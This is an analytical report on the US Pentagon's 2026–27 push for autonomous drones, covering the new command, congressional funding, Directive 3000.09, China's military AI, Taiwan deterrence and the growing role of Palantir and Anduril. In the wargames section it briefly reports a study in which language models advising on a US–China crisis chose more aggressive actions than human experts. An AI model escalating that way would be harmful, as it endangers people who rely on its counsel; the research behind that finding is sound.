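- By 7 January 2027, send President Trump a nominee for commander.
- By 1 October 2027, reach "initial operational capability", the point at which the command can begin its work.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. The command could therefore begin without a vote, though probably in a weaker form.

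The stated reason for the drones has shifted since 2023. Hicks spoke of the mass of China's forces, while Hegseth spoke mainly of how drones had changed warfare. He drew his lesson from Ukraine, where he thought the advantage came from adapting quickly rather than from any one type of drone. The memo's mission statement refers to "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than it cost to build, which a military might want to do against any opponent.

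The command would create senior posts and careers, and give drone makers one very large customer. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, was a special guest at Hegseth's speech. Hegseth used the speech to name Luckey, Elon Musk and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich as co-directors of a separate project on the future of war. Luckey's appointment gives a supplier a formal role in describing the wars for which the Pentagon will buy weapons, though it does not show that the command is unnecessary.

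### The money

The Group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended on 30 September 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was uncertain from the start because it depended on a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that can pass the Senate by simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said that reconciliation suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology because it gave officials more time to spend the money.

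Congress's spending committees left the reconciliation money out of their bills.

| Stage | Amount for the Group |
|---|---|
| Received, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for 2027, regular budget | about $1 billion |
| Requested for 2027, reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | $3 billion, described as additional |

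The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee, which also gave the counter-drone task force $1.4 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* does not make clear whether its $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion requested. Either way, the Group would receive less than a tenth of what the Pentagon wanted. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) listed the Group among those that would lose the most if reconciliation failed.

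In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate committee objected to paying for lasting needs with "one-time infusions of cash", not to drones themselves. It also complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee offered far less than the Pentagon asked for, but put the Group's extra money in the regular budget so that more of the drone work would continue from year to year. This would make drones more routine, because a regular budget line is easier to renew than a one-time surge.

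In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without reconciliation the department would have to decide how many of its costly weapons to give up to buy cheap autonomous ones, as Freedberg (2026) reported in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*. The Senate committee's bill instead includes $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35 fighters, more than it adds for the Group.

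In October Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money to scale up autonomous systems, and said the Pentagon would go from hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones to millions. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, cautioned that this might not be the same money as the $53.6 billion, but the similar size and shared route through reconciliation suggest that it was. The new command also needs the reconciliation bill, which was to provide its start-up money, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*.

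The Republicans then lost the House of Representatives in the November elections. Trump and Hegseth renewed their appeal for the full $350 billion reconciliation package, which included the drones (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). A week later House Republicans told Axios that the Senate's plan had no chance without spending cuts to pay for it. Jodey Arrington, the outgoing chair of the House Budget Committee, said he did not believe it had the votes (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*).

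By 3 December Senate leaders were working on a package to extend government funding beyond 11 December, pass the annual defence policy bill and possibly add money for munitions. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the size of the full-year defence budget was still unsettled. It quoted Linda Bilmes, a Harvard budget specialist, who said the $1.5 trillion request "didn't have any grounding in actual military need". Stopgap bills usually hold programmes near the previous year's level, which for the Group was $225.9 million. The Pentagon has announced a command for millions of drones, but Congress has not yet agreed to buy them.

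### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It also does not require a person to approve every strike, although people often think it does.

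The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the forces use them. Developers must show, among other things, that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and that operators can understand it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. Supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt because a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond. The 2023 revision also exempted supervised weapons that protect deployed drones by attacking equipment and not people. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

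Supporters of the directive's wording say that no single level of human judgement would suit both a ship under missile attack and an air strike in a city. Critics object that "appropriate" sets no minimum. An officer who sends a swarm into an area and lets it find its own targets for an hour might satisfy the directive, though few people would say the officer had decided on each attack.

The planned scale and speed of the drone programme will also strain the review process. The directive requires new testing when software changes alter how a weapon behaves. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the 2027 request, said drones now change within weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. Reviewers will have to work much faster or treat more changes as minor. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive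 without a vote in Congress, although a law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days. China has published no comparable rule for its forces.

### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese military writers divide modern war into three stages. "Mechanised" war relied on engines and firepower, and "informatised" war on sensors and networks. In "intelligentised" war, AI helps commanders understand the battle and decide faster than the enemy, while uncrewed systems do more of the fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". At the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi promised to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". China's programme was therefore under way before Hicks announced Replicator.

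On 3 September 2025 the PLA showed some of the results at a parade in Beijing marking 80 years since the end of the Second World War. The display included stealthy combat drones, uncrewed helicopters, robotic ground vehicles, large underwater drones and lasers for shooting drones down. The parade proved that China had built these machines, but not how many it had or whether they would work in a war. Governments choose what to put in a parade, and they sometimes want to look stronger than they are, as Khrushchev did when he boasted about missile production.

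Procurement notices are better evidence, because the PLA wrote them to find suppliers, not to impress foreigners. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University searched more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) they estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a little under 1 per cent of China's official defence budget. Much of the money went on analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, and helping vehicles navigate and recognise targets. A later Georgetown study found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, won by 1,560 organisations. Both totals leave out secret purchases, and the two studies collected their data differently, so the difference between the totals does not measure growth.

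Chinese defence researchers are less confident about the PLA's use of AI than the parade suggested. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, read 59 articles by Chinese military and defence-industry researchers for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of these researchers worried that the PLA lacked good battlefield data, reliable networks and adequate testing, and some feared that AI could cause a conflict to escalate by accident. They may have exaggerated these problems to win research money, just as American officers may exaggerate China's strengths. Still, the problems resemble those that slowed Replicator.

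China's clearest advantage is its manufacturing capacity. The Chinese company DJI makes well over half of the world's commercial drones, and Chinese firms dominate the supply of batteries, motors and motor magnets. When China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone. The PLA needs drones with longer ranges and more jam-resistant radios than civilian models have, but a country that already makes millions of small drones can probably expand military production faster than one that must first build a supply chain. American officials therefore have reason to worry even if estimates of the PLA's current stock are wrong.

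### How each government uses the other

In 2014 the Pentagon began the Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to use robotics and AI to counter Chinese and Russian progress with missiles. Chinese strategists studied it closely. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American researcher Elsa Kania wrote that they saw it as both a threat and a guide to where war was heading. They were also struck when AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

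In its 2019 white paper, China accused the United States of provoking competition among major powers and warned that the PLA risked falling a technological generation behind. Two years later, in a paper for the United Nations on military AI, China urged countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". American officials can point to the PLA's purchases as proof that China does not follow its own advice. The Senate committee listed China first among the "increasingly aligned adversaries" it cited to justify its 2027 budget.

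This looks like the spiral model, in which each side believes the other forced it to arm. But misunderstanding cannot explain all of it, because the two governments disagree about Taiwan and could still want more drones even if they understood each other perfectly. China treats American weapons on the island as help for a breakaway province, while the United States treats Chinese landing ships as preparation for conquest.

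### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, rejected the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). An arms race requires abnormally fast growth, and Scharre argued that military AI was not growing that fast. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon had spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. He also compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which armies adopted for many purposes without anyone calling it an arms race. On this view, the United States and China are modernising as armed forces always do.

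The comparison with electricity works well for AI as a whole, which includes software for payrolls and spare parts. It works less well for drones that attack ships, because people can count the drones and a rival can respond with more of its own or with more defences.

The 2027 budget request bears most directly on Scharre's point about money. The Pentagon asked for about $75 billion, or 5 per cent of its $1.5 trillion request, for drones, defences against them and related systems such as uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters. For 2026 it had sought $16.5 billion for autonomous systems and counter-drone weapons, about 1.6 per cent of a total of $1,055 billion, calculated from White House (2026) figures. The share roughly tripled in a year, though the categories may not match exactly.

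Much of the money was not for autonomous weapons, though. Oliverio breaks the $53.6 billion down into $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion to counter them, $13.5 billion to supply forces under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for staff and institutions. Collaborative autonomy, the software that lets drones work together, is only 0.3 per cent of the whole request. Whether the sum is small therefore depends on what one counts, which could put it at 0.3 per cent or 5 per cent. Congress has provided little of the money so far. The $6.2 billion that the Senate committee highlighted for drones and counter-drone systems is about 0.6 per cent of its bill, close to the share Scharre thought too small for an arms race.

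China's official defence budget rose by 7.0 to 7.2 per cent in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no surge after the United States announced Replicator in 2023. But the Pentagon believes that true spending is much higher, and China could have shifted money rapidly towards drones while the total grew steadily.

The timing also supports Scharre's point about ordinary modernisation. Both countries watched the war in Ukraine, and both would probably want far more drones even if the other did not exist. Richardson's equations run into the same identification problem, because two countries that respond to the same third event can look as if they are responding to each other. Replicator is the best evidence that one country reacted to the other, because Hicks designed it to counter China's advantage in numbers. The 2027 request is weaker evidence, since the officials who presented it mainly cited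 Ukraine.

On the evidence so far, the United States has asked for abnormally fast growth but has not paid for it, and nobody has shown that China is arming abnormally fast in response. The two countries are competing but do not yet meet the strict definition of an arms race. That could change within a year or two if Congress provides the money. Scharre did not think his argument made the competition safe, because two militaries that fear falling behind may both skip testing even if neither is spending much.

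### How cheap drones could defeat an invasion

To invade Taiwan, China would have to ship a large army across the strait, land it on the few suitable beaches or capture a port, and keep it supplied. The ships would be large, slow and crowded together, and sinking enough of them would end the invasion even if China's air force and missiles survived. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to make the invaders' lives "utterly miserable for a month" while the rest of the American forces arrived.

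The number of drones in an attack matters because a ship's defences can run out of interceptors. Suppose a group of transports and escorts can shoot down 80 drones before it has to reload, and each drone that gets through has a 10 per cent chance of disabling a ship. An attack by 100 drones gets 20 through and disables about two ships. An attack by 300 gets 220 through and disables about 22. Tripling the number of drones increases the damage elevenfold because the first 80 only use up the interceptors. If a drone costs $100,000 and an interceptor $1 million, the larger attack costs the defenders of Taiwan $30 million and the fleet $80 million, plus the cost of the disabled ships.

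This is deterrence by denial, since the drones don't threaten Chinese cities. They would also make up for a shortage of long-range anti-ship missiles. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes 24 runs of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. China failed to conquer Taiwan in most of them, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and the United States typically used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. Cheap drones might let it keep attacking the invasion fleet after those missiles ran out.

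The small attack drones used in Ukraine fly perhaps 10 to 20 kilometres, enough to defend a beach but not to reach a fleet in the middle of the Taiwan Strait. A small warhead may also wreck a ship's radar without stopping the ship. Drones with longer ranges and bigger warheads cost more, so commanders can afford to lose fewer. China would jam the radio links between drones and their operators, which is the main military reason for letting software find and follow the target.

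*Swarms over the Strait* (2024), by Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell, warned that on current trends China would have the advantage in a drone war over Taiwan. China could use cheap drones to wear down the island's air defences before a landing, just as the Americans hope to use them against the air defences of the invasion fleet. According to the report, a mixture of cheap and advanced drones would still help the defence, provided the United States and Taiwan had them in place before the war, because ships and aircraft might not be able to deliver more once the fighting began.

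Taiwan has started to buy drones. In June 2024 the United States approved the sale of about 1,000 attack drones to the island, and in November 2025 President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget that included some 200,000 drones. The opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, resisted the budget, so funding was the obstacle in Taiwan, as it was in Washington.

Even if Taiwan could defend its beaches, China could blockade the island, which imports nearly all its energy, and attack drones could not replace the lost fuel supplies. If drones make an invasion look hopeless, Chinese leaders might give up on force, or they might choose a blockade instead. Denial could therefore prevent an invasion without bringing peace to Taiwan.

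### Why drones might make an attack more likely

Some of the danger comes from announcing a weapon before it is ready. A Chinese leader who expects the odds of taking Taiwan to improve with each year of shipbuilding has a reason to wait, but loses it if American drones threaten to reverse the trend. Suppose China puts its chance of success at 40 per cent now and expects it to fall to 20 per cent once the drones arrive. If success is worth 100 and China would suffer losses of 30 whether it won or not, an attack is worth 10 today and −10 later. A government that had been waiting for better odds might decide to attack before the drones arrive.

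The argument holds only if China already thinks an invasion is a good bet. If China puts its chances at 25 per cent, attacking today is worth −5, and it has no reason to hurry just because its odds may get worse. Supporters of denial can add that the United States would be foolish to leave Taiwan weak for fear that strengthening it would provoke an attack. This is a persuasive case for arming Taiwan, but it also favours doing so quietly, whereas the United States gave China two years' public notice of Replicator's deadline and then missed it.

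In a crisis, how the forces store and control their drones will matter more than how many they have. If most of the drones sit in a few depots or depend on one network, China has an incentive to strike first and destroy the depots or cut the network. Scattering small launchers that can work alone across the island would remove much of that incentive. But this would require more autonomy, so making the force better able to survive a surprise attack may reduce human control once the fighting starts.

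Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the United States was neglecting the assurances that deterrence requires. In their view, a threat works only if the other side believes that it will be safe if it complies, so China has less reason to hold back if it thinks Taiwan will move towards formal independence anyway. They wanted stronger defences as well as assurances that the United States would not support independence. Hicks described Replicator as a way to make Chinese leaders conclude each day that "today is not the day" to attack, but she did not offer to slow it down if China built fewer landing ships or drones.

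### Wargames and lost drones

Drones also let governments take risks without endangering a pilot. Two fears are that governments will use them more aggressively and that machines will react to each other faster than people can intervene. Researchers cannot test these fears in a real war over Taiwan, so they have used wargames, in which people play national leaders in an invented crisis.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China and the American side both had advanced autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines to show resolve, much as a government might put its bombers on alert. Wong and her colleagues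 concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, because sending people into danger shows that a government cares about the outcome. A single exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

*Wargame of Drones* (2022), by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a more controlled design. He put groups of national security professionals through similar crises but varied whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew. The groups were more restrained when the other side shot down a drone, because nobody had died and they felt less pressure to retaliate. A survey experiment and historical cases supported the result. In a 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, he argued that drones lead states to begin more confrontations but make those confrontations easier to contain.

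The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Lin-Greenberg examined how people respond to losing a human-controlled drone, while the RAND game included machines that could act before anyone decided how to respond. A military that uses drones could benefit from the restraint Lin-Greenberg found, but it could lose that benefit if it lets them return fire automatically.

Events since then mostly fit his findings, and the responses seemed to depend on whether people had died rather than on whether a drone was involved. Taiwan shot down a civilian drone from China over one of its outlying islets in September 2022, and no fighting followed. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, causing it to crash, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force. But when a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024,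 the United States bombed more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

Researchers have also begun to test software that might advise commanders. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts and language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models chose many of the same actions as the experts but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario or instructions affected their choices. These results don't show how the far more capable models of 2026 behave, but they are a reason to test those models.

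None of this evidence comes from a war like the one the Pentagon is preparing for. In May 2025 India and Pakistan sent hundreds of drones at each other over several days, and the fighting still grew to include missile strikes on air bases before they agreed to a ceasefire. Drones that sank troopships in the Taiwan Strait would kill thousands of people, and Chinese leaders would have little reason to respond less harshly just because the drones had no pilots.

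## Palantir, Anduril and the new arms suppliers

Much of the money the Pentagon wants for drones and targeting software would go to companies that sold it almost nothing fifteen years ago. The best known are Palantir, whose software combines and analyses data, and Anduril, which makes drones, sensors and the software that connects them. Both are far smaller than the older arms makers, but investors value them as though they will become very large. That would require governments to place large orders for many years, so both companies benefit when Americans fear China and Russia. It is harder to show that they have changed what governments buy.

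### Building first and selling afterwards

The Pentagon traditionally buys a new weapon by writing a requirement and having companies bid to develop it. The winner often works under a cost-plus contract, in which the government pays the company's allowable costs and a fee. The fee is usually fixed in advance, so an overrun does not raise it. This arrangement suits a weapon that nobody has built before and only one customer can buy, but the company has little reason to hurry because it loses little if the work takes years longer than planned.

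Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Alex Karp, now Palantir's chief executive, started the company after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They thought that software for spotting fraud could also spot terrorists. Palmer Luckey and other technology entrepreneurs founded Anduril in 2017. Both companies used investors' money to build products before looking for buyers. Anduril first sold camera towers to the American border authorities, then used the towers' software, Lattice, in drones and munitions.

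Suppose a company spends $200 million of its own money developing a drone that costs $60,000 to make and sells for $100,000. It has to sell 5,000 to break even. If the armed forces want only 1,000, the company loses $160 million. Because the company bears that loss, taxpayers don't pay for failed designs, but the company needs a large order before anyone has decided how many drones the forces require. The incentive to seek large orders is even stronger for software, because another copy costs almost nothing to make.

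Old and new suppliers differ less clearly than the new ones suggest. Boeing has lost heavily on fixed-price contracts for a tanker and a training aircraft, and the Pentagon pays for some of the newer firms' development through prototype contracts. But the new firms have moved well beyond prototypes. According to Mathews (2026) in *Fortune*, the Pentagon began in March 2026 to give a few of them the large fixed-price deals that established contractors have long had.

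### Small revenues and large valuations

Anduril and Palantir have entered the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) annual ranking of the world's 100 largest arms companies for the first time, in 80th and 93rd place. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anduril's arms revenue rose by 115 per cent to $2.0 billion and Palantir's by 67 per cent to $1.4 billion, the fastest growth on the list. The combined arms revenue of all 100 companies reached a record $766 billion.

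Anduril and Palantir together account for less than half of one per cent of the total. Arms revenue at Lockheed Martin, the largest company, grew by only 2.8 per cent to $68.3 billion, but that increase of about $1.9 billion was more than Anduril and Palantir added between them.

Investors care more about the growth rates. Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, describes a sale of employees' shares in October 2026 at a price that valued Anduril at $90 billion, about 41 times its 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion. For the buyers to earn 10 per cent a year for ten years, Anduril would have to be worth about $233 billion at the end of that time. If the market then valued it at four times its annual sales, which would be generous for an arms maker, it would need sales of about $58 billion a year, more than the 2025 arms sales of any company except Lockheed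 Martin.

A single surge in spending would not be enough, because Anduril would need the sales in this example every year. The Pentagon requested nearly that much for drones in 2027, $54.6 billion, but the request covered many suppliers. The orders would also have to come fairly soon, because venture funds usually aim to return their investors' money within about ten years. According to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026), defence technology companies raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with $9.6 billion in all of 2025.

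Anduril could grow without a larger defence budget by taking business from older contractors or selling abroad. In 2025, Australia's navy signed a five-year, $1.1 billion contract with Anduril for underwater drones. Palantir also sells to hospitals, banks and manufacturers, so its value, about $324 billion in February 2026, depends less on war. High valuations give both companies a reason to want an arms race, but neither strictly needs one.

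### Palantir's Army agreement and Maven

On 31 July 2025 the U.S. Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, though the Army said it was not committed to spending that amount. The agreement replaced 75 existing contracts, 15 with Palantir directly and 60 related ones. Much of it therefore repackaged business Palantir already had. The Army expected to save money through volume discounts and by avoiding resellers' fees.

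By May 2026 the government had committed $414.1 million, about 4 per cent of the ceiling, according to *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions*, an entry in Federal Compass' contract database. At that pace the total would reach roughly $5 billion in ten years. The database records one offer, as expected for an agreement meant to combine contracts for one company's products.

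Palantir's most important military product is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Palantir, Google and others to find people and objects in drone and satellite images. Maven now combines those images with many other kinds of data, including radar and phone locations, to help officers choose targets. People are supposed to approve the strikes.

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract to give thousands of users at five military commands access to Maven. In 2025 the Pentagon added $795 million to the contract, raising its ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. One of the clearest signs that military AI is becoming normal came in March 2026, when Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with its own long-term place in the budget.

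The number of Maven users doubled in 2026, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. "Everybody wants this," he said (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If so, the demand came from officers fighting a war. But Mazol also said that the Pentagon was spreading the system to all the commands, and people readily sign up for software their headquarters provides. User numbers also don't measure whether their decisions improved.

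### Anduril's Lattice contract

In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril an even larger agreement, worth up to $20 billion over as many as ten years. It combined more than 120 separate purchasing actions and centres on Lattice, software that links sensors and weapons from different makers, identifies objects and passes the information to operators. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters "There's no money attached to it", according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). The first order, to use Lattice as the Pentagon's command software for shooting down drones, was for $87 million, about 0.4 per cent of the maximum.

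| Contract | Ceiling | Known commitment or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir, Army agreement | $10 billion | $414.1 million by May 2026 |
| Anduril, Army agreement | $20 billion | $87 million in the first order |
| Microsoft, Army headsets | $22 billion | about $1.5 billion by 2023 |

The headset contract shows how far a contract's ceiling can be from the final result. The Army hired Microsoft to build goggles that display information over a soldier's view of the battlefield. In tests, most soldiers reported at least one physical impairment, and in 2025 the Army replaced Microsoft with Anduril as lead contractor.

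The agreement is valuable even with no money attached. Steckman called it "an ordering guide" that any federal buyer can use, and expected a push to bring other Pentagon and federal spending under it (DefenseScoop, 2026). An officer buying from Anduril can use prices and terms that the Army has already negotiated, but may have to negotiate new ones to buy from a new competitor. This steers orders towards Anduril even if it does not increase total orders.

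In September 2026 the Army awarded Palantir and Anduril a combined $192 million for eight TITAN ground stations, or $24 million each. *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026) described the award as the start of production. TITAN combines battlefield data to help soldiers find targets and plan their next move.

### Lobbying, campaigns and factories

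Toh and Ayoub (2026) compared the companies' lobbying spending with their defence revenue in *The Business of Military AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Their revenue figures come from American procurement records for the 2025 fiscal year, so they differ from SIPRI's. The last column shows lobbying spending divided by revenue.

| Company | Pentagon revenue, 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
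|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | about $150 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | about $300 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | about $1,900 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | about $4,900 |

The older companies still spend more on lobbying, but Palantir spends about 30 times as much as Lockheed Martin for each dollar it earns from the Pentagon. Part of the gap exists because a small company needs a Washington office as much as a large one does, and because Palantir also lobbies on its work for other agencies. Still, Palantir's lobbying has roughly doubled since 2020 and Anduril's has tripled, as one would expect of companies that see government decisions as the main limit on their growth.

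Marc Andreessen, an early investor in Anduril, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, helped set up Leading the Future in August 2025. It is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and it opposes candidates who want to slow the adoption of AI. Because it opposes AI regulation in general, its creation is weak evidence of an effort to sell more weapons.

Factories may be a more durable source of influence. Older contractors spread production across many congressional districts, so cancelling a weapon eliminates jobs in all of them. Anduril, based in California, has opened plants in Mississippi and Georgia and announced others in Ohio and Rhode Island. It may just need the space and workers, but the legislators who represent those places will have a reason to defend its orders.

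### Executives inside government

Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025, responsible for its business operations and purchasing strategy. He promised to give up his remaining Anduril shares and stay out of most decisions affecting the company's finances. Earlier that year the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. They included Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and executives from OpenAI and Meta. The Army says they have no part in its contracts.

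Technology executives have also helped to write policy. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Lawmakers of both parties put more than 100 of its recommendations into law in 2021. Luckey and Elon Musk have been appointed to Project Meridian, the Pentagon's study of future warfare. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) points out that this lets them shape recommendations that could benefit their companies.

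When asked about Luckey's ties to the Trump administration, Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said, "We win based on the merits." A few days after the appointment, Anduril had announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion. The timing is only weak evidence of favoritism, because contracts of that size usually take months to negotiate.

Rules on recusal and share ownership can stop an official from favouring a former employer, but they do not address the more general belief that military problems call for more AI. People who have spent their careers building AI may sincerely believe this, and a government that takes most of its advice from them will hear few arguments against it. President Eisenhower warned about this kind of unsought influence.

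### Contracts with less oversight

The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires contractors to certify their cost and pricing data when there is too little competition to keep prices down. Congress passed it after finding that defence companies had overcharged the government. Congress has since raised the threshold at which the requirement applies from $100,000 to $10 million and exempted "commercial" products, on the theory that a market already sets their price. The Pentagon has used the commercial exemption for Maven licences and for Anduril's water drones. Toh and Ayoub object that few civilian customers buy software for classified data or drones that can carry weapons, so civilian prices are a poor guide.

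The Pentagon also uses "other transactions", agreements meant for prototypes. They are exempt from many rules on competition and cost disclosure, and companies can keep more of the intellectual property developed with public money. Spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

The new firms did not create this system, and most of the money spent through these agreements has gone to the older contractors. Defenders of looser rules also argue, with good reason, that heavy paperwork protects large companies, which can afford the staff to complete it. Palantir received 40 per cent of its unclassified money in fiscal 2025 through one simplified procedure for commercial technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). But that came to only $27 million, a small part of Palantir's military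 sales.

Hegseth's decision to halve the staff of the office that oversees tests of major weapons may matter more. There were already reasons to test carefully. The Navy halted an exercise off California after problems with drone boats that used Anduril's Lattice software, and Reuters (2025) reported on an Army memo that described a battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir as "very high risk". Anduril says that it fixed the problems with the boats and that tests exist to find such faults, which is a sensible defence of its record but also a reason to keep the testing staff.

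### Dependence on one supplier

Once a command has connected its data to Palantir's software and trained its staff, switching to another supplier becomes expensive. Suppose Palantir charges $60 million a year, a rival offers the same service for $45 million, and switching would cost $40 million. The command would save $15 million a year in fees, so switching would leave it $25 million worse off after one year but $35 million better off after five. An office that looks only one year ahead will therefore stay with Palantir every year.

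Some of the orders run for one year. HigherGov, another contract database, lists a $64.6 million order for Palantir licences in January 2026, which the government placed without competition because it believed only one company could supply them. The Army gave the same reason for a $38.7 million order in March. Smaller firms depend on Palantir too. The drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI use its technology. Anthropic, an AI company, reached military users through Palantir and Amazon, and later fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

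In August 2026 Feinberg went further, directing officials in a memo with the subject line "Funding Palantir" to buy up to $243.9 million of the company's services by 31 March 2027 without a competition, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that he also ordered them to find uses for the software. Buyers usually identify a need before choosing a supplier. Feinberg may have wanted a bulk discount, but outsiders cannot check because the Pentagon has not disclosed which products it is buying. This is the best evidence so far of demand being created around a supplier, though a Pentagon official created it.

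### Do the suppliers create the demand?

Critics believe suppliers inflate threats to sell weapons. Toh and Ayoub argue that technology companies present AI as the difference between winning and losing wars, and themselves as the only ones able to provide it, which helps justify shortcuts in buying and testing. Michael Brenes and William Hartung made a similar case in 2024 for the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy. They stressed venture capital's need for quick returns.

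Roberto González, writing the same year for the Costs of War project at Brown University, counted at least $53 billion in the five largest military contracts with big technology firms between 2018 and 2022. His total adds up the contracts' maximum values, including the $22 billion for Microsoft's headsets, so it greatly overstates what the companies received.

Critics have a good example in Sankar's claim that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China because of regulation and bureaucracy. Nobody has a measure of deterrence that could support the word "empirically", and China has not attacked Taiwan. Sankar also has a commercial interest in the issue, as did Thomas Lanphier, the missile company executive who helped persuade Senator Symington of a missile gap. But Sankar's employer is public knowledge, and he could still be right about the danger.

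Defenders of the new firms reply that the established contractors are the real cartel. A Pentagon report in 2022 found that mergers had reduced the number of major aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to five since the 1990s. Toh and Ayoub agree that this slowed innovation, and they cite Honeywell, an older supplier, which doubled the price of a helicopter engine after the government classed it as commercial. They also warn that a few technology companies could become the next cartel.

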